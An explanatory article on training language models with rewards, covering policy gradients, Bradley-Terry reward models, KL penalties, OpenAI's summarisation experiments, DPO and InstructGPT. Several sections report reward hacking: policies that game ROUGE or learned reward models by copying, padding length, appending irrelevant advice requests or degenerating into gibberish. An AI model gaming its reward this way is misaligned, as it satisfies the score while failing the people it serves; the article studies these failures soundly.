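# Training language models with rewards instead of imitation: InstructGPT, PPO and their limits

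## Copying good answers and pursuing a reward: the two training objectives

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers build one in two broad stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of documents. In fine-tuning, which is much shorter, developers adjust it to answer questions and follow instructions. They can collect good answers and train the model to copy them, or they can let the model write its own answers, give each one a score, called a reward, and train the model to score higher.

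Training on a score is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with trial and error. When the score comes from human judgments, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI developed it for language models in 2019 and 2020, mostly for summarising text, and applied it in 2022 to InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. Later systems took the score from users' ratings, or from automatic checks such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. The method has two well-known weaknesses that stem from what the training maximises. Training can become unstable, and a model can learn to score well without getting any better.

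### Text, one token at a time

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product: the probability of its first token, times the probability of its second token given the first, and so on to the end. Logarithms turn that product into a sum, which is easier to handle:

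log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, and π is the model, which gives each possible reply a probability. In reinforcement learning, π is called a policy.

Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters to maximize the log-probability of existing text. This gives the model a great deal of knowledge but does not specifically train it to answer questions. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes a freshly pretrained model that is given the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with more quiz questions, because quiz pages usually go on that way. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions.

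Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same training objective as pretraining, but on different text. People, or another model, write example replies called demonstrations, and training raises the log-probability of those replies given their prompts. Every token in a demonstration provides a training signal, and the process takes little compute and is fairly predictable. SFT is enough to turn a model that continues web pages into one that answers questions.

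### What copying leaves out

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) lists three faults in this kind of imitation, one of which is that it treats minor and serious errors alike. Suppose a demonstration reads "The trial starts on Tuesday", and the model gives "starts" and "begins" a probability of 0.5 each, then does the same for "Tuesday" and "Thursday". The training objective assigns the same loss in both places, −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Yet writing "begins" would hardly matter, while writing "Thursday" would make the summary false.

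Imitation also copies poor demonstrations. The objective pushes the model to give some probability to every answer in the training set, so a careless answer affects the parameters just as a careful one does.

The remaining fault appears only once the model is in use. During SFT the model predicts the next token of a text that somebody else wrote, but when it generates a reply, it continues its own text. One odd token can lead to a half-written reply unlike anything in the demonstrations, which makes the model's predictions less reliable and another odd token more likely. If each token had a 1% chance of being odd, only about 37% of 100-token replies would contain no odd tokens. Stiennon and colleagues noted that cleverer ways of choosing tokens, such as searching for high-probability sequences, often improve quality but can introduce repetition and other defects.

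Verma claims that an imitator can at best become as good as its demonstrator. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) says more cautiously that imitation methods typically cannot do better than the demonstrator, because most of them either mimic the demonstrator or infer a reward under which the demonstrator already looks nearly optimal.

A model trained only by imitation can sometimes outperform everyone it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model only on transcripts of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They attribute this to low-temperature sampling, which makes likely tokens even more likely. If many mediocre players make different mistakes but tend to agree on the good move, this sampling works rather like a vote and filters out the mistakes. *A Taxonomy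 of Transcendence* (2025) describes two other ways a model can outperform its demonstrators. It can draw on each expert in that expert's own speciality, or combine knowledge from several experts. The taxonomy does not cover the discovery of a skill that none of the sources had.

The narrower claim that remains is that imitation can clean up and recombine what its demonstrators do but cannot discover behaviour that none of them shows. This is unproven, and it is not obvious that training with a reward does much better. In Verma's own small-scale runs, reward training raised accuracy on the first attempt by about two points, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. The claim can be tested against the summarisation experiments, InstructGPT, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 model that learned to reason from automatic checks without demonstrations.

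### Raising the odds of replies that score well

The reward objective does not use demonstrations. Let r(x, y) be the score of reply y to prompt x. Training maximises the expected reward, which is the average score of the policy's own replies.

A small example helps. Take the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" and pretend that only three replies exist:

- Reply A, "It reflects the sea", is wrong but common. The model gives it probability 0.7, and its reward is 0.
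- Reply B, "Because of the atmosphere", is true but thin: probability 0.2, reward 1.
- Reply C, "Air scatters blue light more than red", is the good one: probability 0.1, reward 2.

The expected reward is 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4. A low temperature, which worked well for the chess model, would reduce the expected reward here. At a temperature of 0.5, if each reply counts as a single choice, the probability of reply A rises from 0.7 to about 0.91, because lowering the temperature favors the most common reply regardless of its reward.

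To improve the expected reward, the training algorithm needs to know which way to nudge the parameters. The obstacle is that the policy draws its replies at random, so there is no smooth path from the parameters through the drawn text to the score. The standard way round this is the policy gradient, which Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive from the expected reward in a few lines:

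∇ E[r(x, y)] = E[ (r(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Moving the parameters in the direction ∇ log π(y | x) makes reply y more probable. SFT would take the same direction if y were a demonstration. The policy gradient therefore resembles SFT on the model's own replies, with each reply weighted by how far its score lies above the baseline b. A reply that scores below the baseline gets a negative weight, so the update makes it less probable. SFT has no negative weights, because it trains the model only to make demonstrations more probable.

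The natural baseline is the expected score, here 0.4. Reply A then has a weight of −0.4, reply B +0.6 and reply C +1.6. This difference between the actual and the expected score is called the advantage. Subtracting a baseline does not bias the update, because probabilities always sum to one and so ∇ log π, multiplied by any constant, averages to zero over the policy's own replies. The baseline does reduce the noise. Without it, an update after drawing reply B would push B up merely because its score is positive, and only averaging over many draws would show that C should be pushed up more.

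Training on a reward has two limits. The first is that the reward is one number for the whole reply, so in this simple form the update raises the probability of every token in a good reply, including the clumsy ones. PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, assigns credit more finely and restricts the size of each update. The second limit is that the policy learns only from replies it samples. It samples reply C once in ten attempts, which is often enough to learn from, but a reply with a probability of one in a billion will in practice never come up, however high its reward. A demonstration can supply such a reply, which is a large part of why developers usually run SFT first.

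### Turning comparisons into a score

For many requests, nobody can write down r(x, y) as a formula. People can judge replies, but Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, such as marks out of ten. Choosing the best of several replies is easier. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that choosing is often easier than writing an ideal reply, too, especially for qualities like tone or politeness that have no single correct version.

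The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It supposes that every reply has a hidden score, and that the chance of one reply beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. If the rewards in the sky example came from human comparisons, people would choose reply C over reply B about 73% of the time.

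To learn the scores, developers replace a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number. They train this reward model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, adjusting it to raise the log-probability of the choices people made. The loss, which is the negative of that log-probability, is 0.31 when the model scores the preferred reply 1 point higher than the other and 1.31 when it scores it 1 point lower.

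Only the gaps between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary and adding 5 to every score would change nothing. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their demonstrations. A positive reward therefore doesn't mean that a reply is good in absolute terms, which is another reason to compare each reply with an expected score. The scores also don't capture disagreement. A 73% preference for one reply produces the same score gap whether everyone leans slightly towards it or 73% of people firmly prefer it and the rest firmly prefer the other.

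### The price of moving away

If the reward model were perfect and training succeeded completely, the policy in the sky example would give reply C every time, because that maximises expected reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse. All the probability ends up on the top-scoring reply, or on several if they tie, and the variety of the original model is lost. The reward model is also never perfect, because it learned from a limited set of replies. A policy that moves far from those replies can find text that scores highly but reads badly, which is called over-optimisation.

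The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving. The charge depends on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(π, π_ref) = sum over replies y of π(y | x) · log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here π_ref is the reference model, which stays fixed and is usually the SFT model. The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero when the two models agree exactly. Developers estimate it by letting the policy write replies and averaging the log of the ratio over them. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 nats when training a model to write descriptively and 10 when training it to write cheerfully. At 10 nats, the policy's typical reply is about 22,000 times more probable under the policy than under the reference model.

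SFT also minimises a KL divergence, as Korbak and colleagues note, but with the two distributions swapped, so that the average runs over the demonstrations. This divergence becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to any demonstrated reply, so the model must cover the bad demonstrations as well as the good. The penalty in reward training averages over the policy's own replies, and it stays finite when the policy drops a bad one. In the sky example, dropping reply A and keeping B and C in the same proportion gives a KL divergence of 1.2 nats.

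With the KL penalty, training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where beta (β) sets the price per nat. This objective has an exact best policy:

π_best(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting the formula into the objective and rearranging gives β log Z − β · KL(π, π_best). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the policy equals π_best.

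With beta at 1, the formula multiplies the three replies' reference probabilities by e⁰, e¹ and e². The products are 0.70, 0.54 and 0.74, and dividing each by their sum, 1.98, gives the new probabilities. Halving beta squares the multipliers.

| | Reward | Reference model | Best policy, beta 1 | Best policy, beta 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Reply B | 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
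| Reply C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Expected reward | | 0.40 | 1.02 | 1.62 |
| KL divergence (nats) | | 0 | 0.34 | 1.2 |

At beta 1 the policy still gives the wrong answer more than a third of the time, even though the reward model scores it lowest, because the reference model gave it such a high probability. Giving reply C every time would earn a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of 2.3 nats, for a net score of −0.3, compared with 0.4 for leaving the model untrained. As beta falls towards zero, the policy concentrates on reply C. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general result that the policy concentrates on the highest-reward replies among those to which the reference model gives a nonzero probability. A reply with zero reference probability stays at zero whatever its reward. At beta 1, a reply with a reference probability of one in a billion would need a reward about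 21 points higher to become as likely as a reply that began near certainty.

Actual training only approaches this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues tested this on a task with a known, artificial reward for positive sentiment. They found a significant gap from the optimum after two million training samples, but longer training largely closed it.

Korbak and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion from the formula, which has the form of Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They argue that maximising reward without the penalty ruins a language model, while some methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well, and they therefore credit the divergence. Later practice is hard to reconcile with the strong form of this argument. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he has kept up to date,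 reports that most RLHF still used a KL penalty in 2026, but that many developers who train on automatically checkable answers switch it off. Their models evidently remain usable, perhaps because real training stops well short of the collapsed optimum. Much of the penalty's value plausibly lies in guarding against a faulty reward model, and there is less need for that when a program checks the answers.

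Best-of-n sampling optimizes for the same reward without training the model. The model writes n replies to a prompt, and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. This extra computation must be repeated for every prompt. Researchers can still compare the technique with reinforcement learning because they can measure the KL divergence of the chosen replies from the reference model.

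## Summaries that readers preferred to human ones, 2019 and 2020

Before OpenAI's experiments, most researchers who trained text generators with rewards used a formula to compute the reward. The usual choices were BLEU, which comes from machine translation, and ROUGE, a family of measures for summaries. Both count the words and short phrases that the generated text shares with a reference written by a person. They take very little computation, and the policy gradient can use them because it requires only a score for each output.

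Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained models this way for summarisation, translation and image captioning. The policy received its reward only at the end of each sequence. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word sentences, far too many to start from random parameters, so the team started with a model trained by imitation and let it change slowly from there. The resulting models beat imitation on all three tasks, but they were scored on the same word overlap that the training had maximised.

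Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a summariser of news articles on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Their baseline was the score of the summary the model writes when it always picks the most likely next word. Reward training raised ROUGE-L from 35.5 to 39.1. They also had people score summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10. Average readability fell from 6.76 to 4.18, and relevance from 7.14 to 6.32. One summary, of a report on the Bahrain Grand Prix, broke down into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." Its word-overlap score was 50, compared with about 42 for the imitation-trained model's summary of the same article.

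For example, suppose the reference is "The trial starts on Tuesday". The false summary "The trial starts on Thursday" shares four of its five words, in order, and gets a ROUGE-L of 0.8. The true summary "The court case opens Tuesday" shares only two and gets 0.4. Stray fragments can also raise the score if their words occur in the reference.

Paulus and colleagues restored readability by maximising a weighted mixture of the reward and the old imitation objective. The readability score rose to 7.04, slightly above that of the model trained by imitation alone, while ROUGE-L was 36.9. The KL penalty in later systems has a similar effect, since it also keeps the policy close to a model of ordinary text. However, it doesn't correct the formula's failure to detect factual errors, such as "Thursday" in place of "Tuesday".

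### Five thousand choices

OpenAI replaced the formula with a reward model trained on people's choices. Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and began with two tasks of pure style. The model received a short excerpt from a book and continued it for 24 tokens. Labellers from Scale AI, a data-labelling company, saw four continuations and picked the happiest one or, in the other task, the most vividly descriptive. With four options, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

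P(reply i chosen) = e^(rᵢ) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃) + e^(r₄))

After training on 5,000 human choices per task, the model produced continuations that people preferred to the untrained model's 86% of the time for description and 88% for mood. In one excerpt, three characters walk up to the counter at a police station, and in the trained model's continuation the constable turns to them with a smile. Raising the number of choices to 20,000 brought no clear improvement. The team also trained a policy on a ready-made reward, the output of a classifier that recognises favourable Amazon reviews. Labellers preferred the policy trained on human choices in 77% of cases, presumably because happy scenes in novels have little in common with favourable product reviews.

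In the style tasks, labellers judged only style, so the KL penalty had to keep the continuations coherent and on topic. When Ziegler and colleagues removed it and trained against the review classifier, the policy produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Replacing the penalty with a bonus for randomness gave similar gibberish. A fixed penalty was also hard to tune, because runs with the same beta but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences. In some experiments they therefore adjusted beta during training, by at most 2% per step, until the divergence settled at a chosen target.

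A bug introduced while reorganising the code flipped the sign of the reward, so training pursued what the labellers liked least. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. According to Ziegler and colleagues, the net effect was that training still held the policy close to natural language. The instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, fluently and however innocent the excerpt. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop training, like the cord any Toyota worker can pull to stop the assembly line.

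### The smart copiers

The summarisation experiments used the same method, with up to 60,000 labels, on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and on posts from the discussion site Reddit. Many Reddit users end a long post with a one-line summary headed "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), so researchers have millions of posts with summaries attached. At face value, the results were very strong, with labellers preferring the policy's summaries to the human ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news.

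Ziegler and colleagues called these figures worrisome and described their policy as a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news, and its skill was mostly in choosing which ones. For example, it copied the first three words of a Reddit post in 28% of cases, but in only 0.2% of cases where the post opened with a greeting or a filler such as "hi" or "so". The reward may explain little of even this skill, since the untrained model also skipped such openings. Labellers slightly preferred a much simpler program that returned the first three sentences of the text, which beat the policy 55 to 45 on Reddit and 60 to 40 on news.

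The policy learned to copy partly because copied sentences are usually true. Labellers had instructions to penalise false statements but none about copying. The untrained model copied occasionally, labellers tended to choose those summaries because they were accurate, and training made copying more likely. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each source themselves, they found 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised model. The supervised model paraphrased more, and often swapped names or combined separate sentences incorrectly.

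Labellers had reasons beyond accuracy for preferring copied sentences to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers were saving time by mostly looking for copying, since checking whether a summary's sentences appear in the source is much quicker than checking whether a paraphrase is faithful. When choosing among four summaries, two of the researchers picked the same one about 60% of the time, against 25% by chance, but they agreed with the labellers less than half the time. The policy had learned to produce summaries the labellers preferred, which were not quite what the researchers wanted.

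Quality control was difficult partly because of how the team collected labels. In the online version, labellers kept rating new samples from the policy as it changed, and the software retrained the reward model 19 times during the run. This kept the reward model's training data up to date with the policy. In the offline version, labellers rated only the original model's samples, before reinforcement learning began. Collecting labels online made no difference for style, but labellers preferred the online policy's summaries to the offline policy's about 65% of the time, and the offline policy often got facts wrong. However, the labelling company had to return its answers while training was running, and by the time it identified a careless labeller, some of that person's choices had already been used to train the reward model.

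These comparisons are also noisy, because each policy came from a single expensive run. The policy trained on 60,000 Reddit labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, though the extra labels are unlikely to have made it worse. The team concluded that the next project should collect labels in large batches and keep the reward model fixed while the policy trains.

### Closer work with labellers

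The next project, by Stiennon and colleagues, used models built like GPT-3, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They filtered the Reddit collection down to 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. More than half of the posts came from a single forum about relationships. They gathered 64,832 comparisons, this time between two summaries rather than four, and started reinforcement learning from a model already fine-tuned on the posters' own summaries.

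The biggest change was in how the researchers treated the labellers. Candidates received paid training that showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who stayed were paid by the hour, so they earned nothing extra by rushing, and they could discuss hard cases with the researchers in a shared chat room. Before reading a post, labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean on its own, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss. The researchers dismissed the weakest performers. On a shared set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

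Readers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The figure for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy was about 70%. Its summaries were longer than the posters', though, and a longer summary can cover more. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted the winner of each comparison from the two summaries' sources and the ratio of their lengths. For summaries of equal length, the larger policy's figure fell to about 65%. Length accounted for roughly a third of its advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

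Beating the posters' own summaries is easier than it sounds. The posters were amateurs writing in a hurry, and labellers gave full marks to only 23% of their summaries, against 45% of the larger policy's. One poster asks for tips before his first ever date, a trip to the beach with a girl he met at a festival. His own summary reads "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which gives a rather different impression of his situation. The trained policy's summary mentions that it is his first ever date, as well as the cycling, the beach and his nerves.

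The heavy copying seen in 2019 did not return in 2020. About 46% of the word pairs in the larger policy's Reddit summaries also appeared in the post, slightly fewer than in the supervised model's. The new labellers rated simple extracts from the posts poorly, whereas in 2019 labellers had preferred the first three sentences to the poster's own summary 97% of the time. The projects had different length limits and filtering, but such a large reversal suggests the earlier labellers really were taking a shortcut.

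With news articles, labellers still favoured the opening sentences, and here the preference seems to have been reasonable. Stiennon and colleagues examined 143 comparisons and found 20 in which a labeller strongly preferred the opening to the human summary. In 13 of those, the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained something that was not in the article. The human summaries were highlights from the news sites, written for readers who had already seen the headline.

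The researchers also ran their Reddit models on news articles without any further training. Labellers rated overall quality from 1 to 7:

| Source of the news summary | Average length in characters | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B model, reward-trained on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
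| First three sentences | 475 | 6.23 |

The reward-trained model's news summaries were nearly as good as those of a model that had trained on news, and little more than half as long. What it had learned evidently applied beyond relationship advice.

### Too much of a good reward

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could optimise a policy against a reward model before its summaries got worse. They trained policies against an earlier reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and had labellers compare each policy's summaries with the posters' own. The summaries improved at first. With further optimisation, the preference predicted by the reward model kept rising while labellers' actual preference fell, and eventually the model's scores became anti-correlated with human judgment.

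The most extreme policy was 250 nats from the supervised model, compared with 18 and 14 nats for the two policies in the main results. For a post about a broken fridge, it wrote that the landlord "stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The rest of the summary consists of profanity aimed at the landlord and pleas for help. Most of the published samples follow the same template whatever the post is about, but still convey the gist.

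Tests of the final reward models suggest where such a template comes from. The researchers took summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The smaller reward model scored the version with the irrelevant question higher about two-thirds of the time. Most posts in the training data do ask for advice, so a closing request for advice was usually a sign of a good summary, and a policy optimized hard for reward could add one to every summary. The reward models also tended to score longer summaries higher. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model ranked the improved version first less than two-thirds of the time, while people did so about 76% of the time.

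In other respects the larger reward model performed well. It detected swapped roles between people in a summary 97% of the time, and its judgements matched labellers' about as often as labellers agreed with one another. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8. These gains are modest, and accuracy on ordinary summaries doesn't guarantee accuracy on the strange ones that a heavily optimised policy produces.

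ROUGE was much worse. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs written by a supervised model, and on about 50%, the level of chance, when the reward-trained policy had written both summaries. The reward model agreed with labellers on 62% of those latter pairs. Stiennon and colleagues also compared the two as optimisation targets, using best-of-n sampling with up to 2,048 summaries per post. Picking by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and at a much lower level of human preference, than picking by the reward model. A learned reward therefore delays over-optimisation but doesn't prevent it. Later researchers fitted equations to similar curves, using a simulated judge instead of labellers.

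Comparing best-of-n with PPO suggests that most of the improvement came from the reward model. Best-of-n's KL divergence from the supervised model is log n − (n − 1)/n, or only about 3.2 nats for n = 64. PPO diverged further from that model to reach the same average reward, yet labellers found the two sets of summaries about equally good. Reinforcement learning trained the policy to produce the improved summaries directly.

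### Was it the reward that beat imitation?

The reward-trained model scored 61% and the supervised one 43%, but the two methods learned from different people, so the experiment doesn't quite show that training on a reward beats training on demonstrations. The supervised models copied Reddit users, while the reward came from trained labellers who spent thousands of hours on the task. If those labellers had spent the same hours writing summaries, a supervised model could have copied much better examples. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison needs this baseline, and say they couldn't afford it.

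The labellers who judged the final summaries also came from the workforce whose judgments had trained the reward model. This favoured the policy, which had been trained to match their tastes, and it made the 2019 results misleading. It is less of a concern for the 2020 results, because labellers agreed with researchers on 73% of the final comparisons, as often as they agreed with each other.

The experiment shows that a policy can end up better than the demonstrations it started from, even at equal length, when the reward comes from people who can recognise a better summary. It does not show whether the policy wrote better summaries than those same people would have written. Stiennon and colleagues expected comparisons to be most useful where good demonstrations take great skill or time, and a 48-token summary of a Reddit post does not obviously require either.

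### Reinforcement learning without new information

A further puzzle is why a reward model should help at all once the comparisons have been collected. All the reward model's information comes from these comparisons, and the policy then learns from the reward model. Passing data through an intermediate step can lose information about its source but never add any (a basic theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality). The policy's own samples add none either, because no person rates them. Training the policy directly on the comparisons should therefore work at least as well.

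A direct method exists. It follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which can be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log[ π_best(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β · log Z

The Z term cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared. In the sky example with beta at 1, the best policy makes reply C about 3.7 times as probable as the reference model does, and reply B about 1.4 times. The logarithms of those factors differ by 1, which is the gap between the two rewards. Any policy can therefore also serve as a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, puts this implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts the policy until it predicts people's choices. DPO does not require a separate reward model or any text generated by the policy during training.

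Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that reinforcement learning on a learned reward produces the same policy as DPO under three ideal conditions: the separate reward model can express exactly the same reward functions as the policy, the policy network can represent the optimum, and both stages of training succeed completely.

Experimental results differ from what the theorem predicts. Swamy and colleagues returned to the Reddit summaries, using small open models called Pythia. They trained one policy by DPO on the human comparisons. For the other, they trained a separate reward model on the same comparisons, had the policy write 25 summaries of each post, paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and ran DPO on those pairs. As in PPO, this second policy learned from its own scored samples, though the algorithm was different. Using DPO for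 both policies removed the choice of algorithm as a possible confounder. With GPT-4o as the judge, the policy that learned from its own samples won by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed about the same when they trained on smaller fractions of the data. Sampling and scoring even improved a policy they had already trained with DPO on the same comparisons.

They then tried to rule out explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the result, which suggests that the advantage didn't come from extra samples making optimisation easier. The advantage also didn't depend on the reward model having seen varied summaries, because it persisted when a single model had written all of them. Separate reward models predicted unseen human choices better than the implicit rewards of policies. That could account for the advantage, but it doesn't explain why two networks with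 the same starting point and training data should differ.

The answer they favour is a generation-verification gap, meaning that for many tasks, a rule for judging answers is simpler than a procedure for producing them. In a maze, for example, judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while walking the maze requires the right turn at every junction. A learner with limited data may learn the judging rule long before it has seen enough examples to determine every turn, and it can then use the rule to find the turns by trial and error. This computation works out what the rule already implies, as a proof does with its axioms, without adding new information. In statistical terms, direct training has to search among all policies, while the two-stage method searches only among those that are optimal for some simple reward.

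If this is right, the advantage should vanish where judging is no easier than producing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They cut the summaries to two words, which made producing one about as simple as judging it, and the advantage shrank to about one percentage point at best. They also replaced human preference with ROUGE-L. A perfect judge for ROUGE-L would have to know the reference summary of every post, and anyone who knows that can write it down. The advantage disappeared in this test. The policy had not reached a ceiling, because a second pass of ordinary DPO still raised the score slightly.

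Both results fit the hypothesis, but both have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries leave little room for one to be better than another. A reward model that can't see the reference summary will predict ROUGE-L poorly on a new post, and a poor reward model would be useless whatever made it poor. The hypothesis also implies that the advantage should fade as comparisons become plentiful, but the available data showed no sign of that. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they failed to refute the hypothesis, and almost all their experiments concern Reddit summaries.

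### What the Hamiltonian cycle test refutes

Implicit reward models, the kind DPO trains, tend to rank unseen replies less accurately than separate reward models do. A related explanation, intuitive but now in doubt, is that an implicit reward model has to learn to produce good replies as well as recognise them, and ranks them less accurately when producing them is harder than recognising them.

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove this account wrong. The implicit reward depends on how much more probable a reply has become, not on how probable it is. To score every correct reply above every incorrect one by a margin δ, the policy needs to raise the total probability of correct replies by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With δ = 2 and β = 1, that factor is about 7.4. If the reference model gives correct replies a total probability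 of one in a billion, the policy can rank replies perfectly while producing a correct one less than once in a hundred million attempts.

The theorem shows only that such a policy can exist, so the researchers also trained one. The task was to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no fast general method for finding one is known. On unseen networks, the implicit reward model told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than a separate reward model at 98.0%, but it never generated a correct route.

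Razin and colleagues instead blame implicit reward models' sensitivity to wording. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole reply, which largely reflects meaning. An implicit one adds up the log-probabilities of particular tokens, so raising the score of one phrasing can lower the score of another that means the same. They trained both kinds to favour replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed, then tested them on reworded replies. The separate reward models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit ones ranked only about 2% correctly. With ordinary chat data, the separate models still did better on paraphrases and translations, but by a smaller margin. When the subject changed, for example from chat to mathematics, implicit reward models did as well or better.

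This refutes the claim that implicit reward models rank badly because they must also learn to generate. It doesn't show that judging is as hard to learn as producing, or that policies gain nothing from training on their own scored samples. It does weaken part of Swamy and colleagues' case, because they had counted the better accuracy of separate reward models as evidence that a judging rule is simpler to learn. If sensitivity to wording causes that difference in accuracy, reinforcement learning could help for a more mundane reason. A policy that trains on its own samples produces many phrasings that aren't in the comparison data, and a separate reward model handles those better.

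## InstructGPT, 2022: one reward for many kinds of request

A summariser does one job, and its judges can agree beforehand on what makes a good summary. In 2022 OpenAI applied the same method to whatever its customers typed. It started from GPT-3, a 2020 language model that customers used through a programming interface (API) for stories, advertisements, lists of ideas, chat and much else. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, using one reward model to score every kind of reply, and called the results InstructGPT.

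The work had three steps, each with its own prompts:

| Step | Training prompts | Written by labellers | Sent by customers | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A demonstration |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 replies |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Labellers wrote most of the SFT prompts because the project needed instructions before it had a model that people would give them to. The customers' prompts came from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where OpenAI notified users that it could train on what they wrote. The researchers took at most about 200 prompts from each customer, removed personal details from the training data, and kept prompts from customers in the test set out of training. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked for a piece of writing, such as a short story about a bear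 who befriends a seal at the beach, while only 4% asked for a summary.

About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, wrote the demonstrations and ranked the replies. Because the requests could touch on violence, politics or sex, candidates first took a test in which they flagged sensitive passages, ranked replies and answered sensitive prompts. The researchers favoured candidates who agreed with them at least 75% of the time.

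### Up to 36 comparisons from one ranking

Ranking several replies to a prompt yields more comparisons than judging a single pair. A ranking of K replies contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 replies give 6 comparisons and 9 give 36.

These comparisons overlap heavily. When the researchers first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, each reply could appear in as many as eight different training updates. The reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, meaning that it fitted the replies it had seen but predicted choices between new ones poorly. The researchers then put all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch. The model scores each of the nine replies once, the software computes all 36 differences from those scores, and the replies affect the parameters in one update. This ended the overfitting and required much less computation. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss averaged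 over the prompt's pairs, so a prompt with nine replies doesn't count six times as much as a prompt with four.

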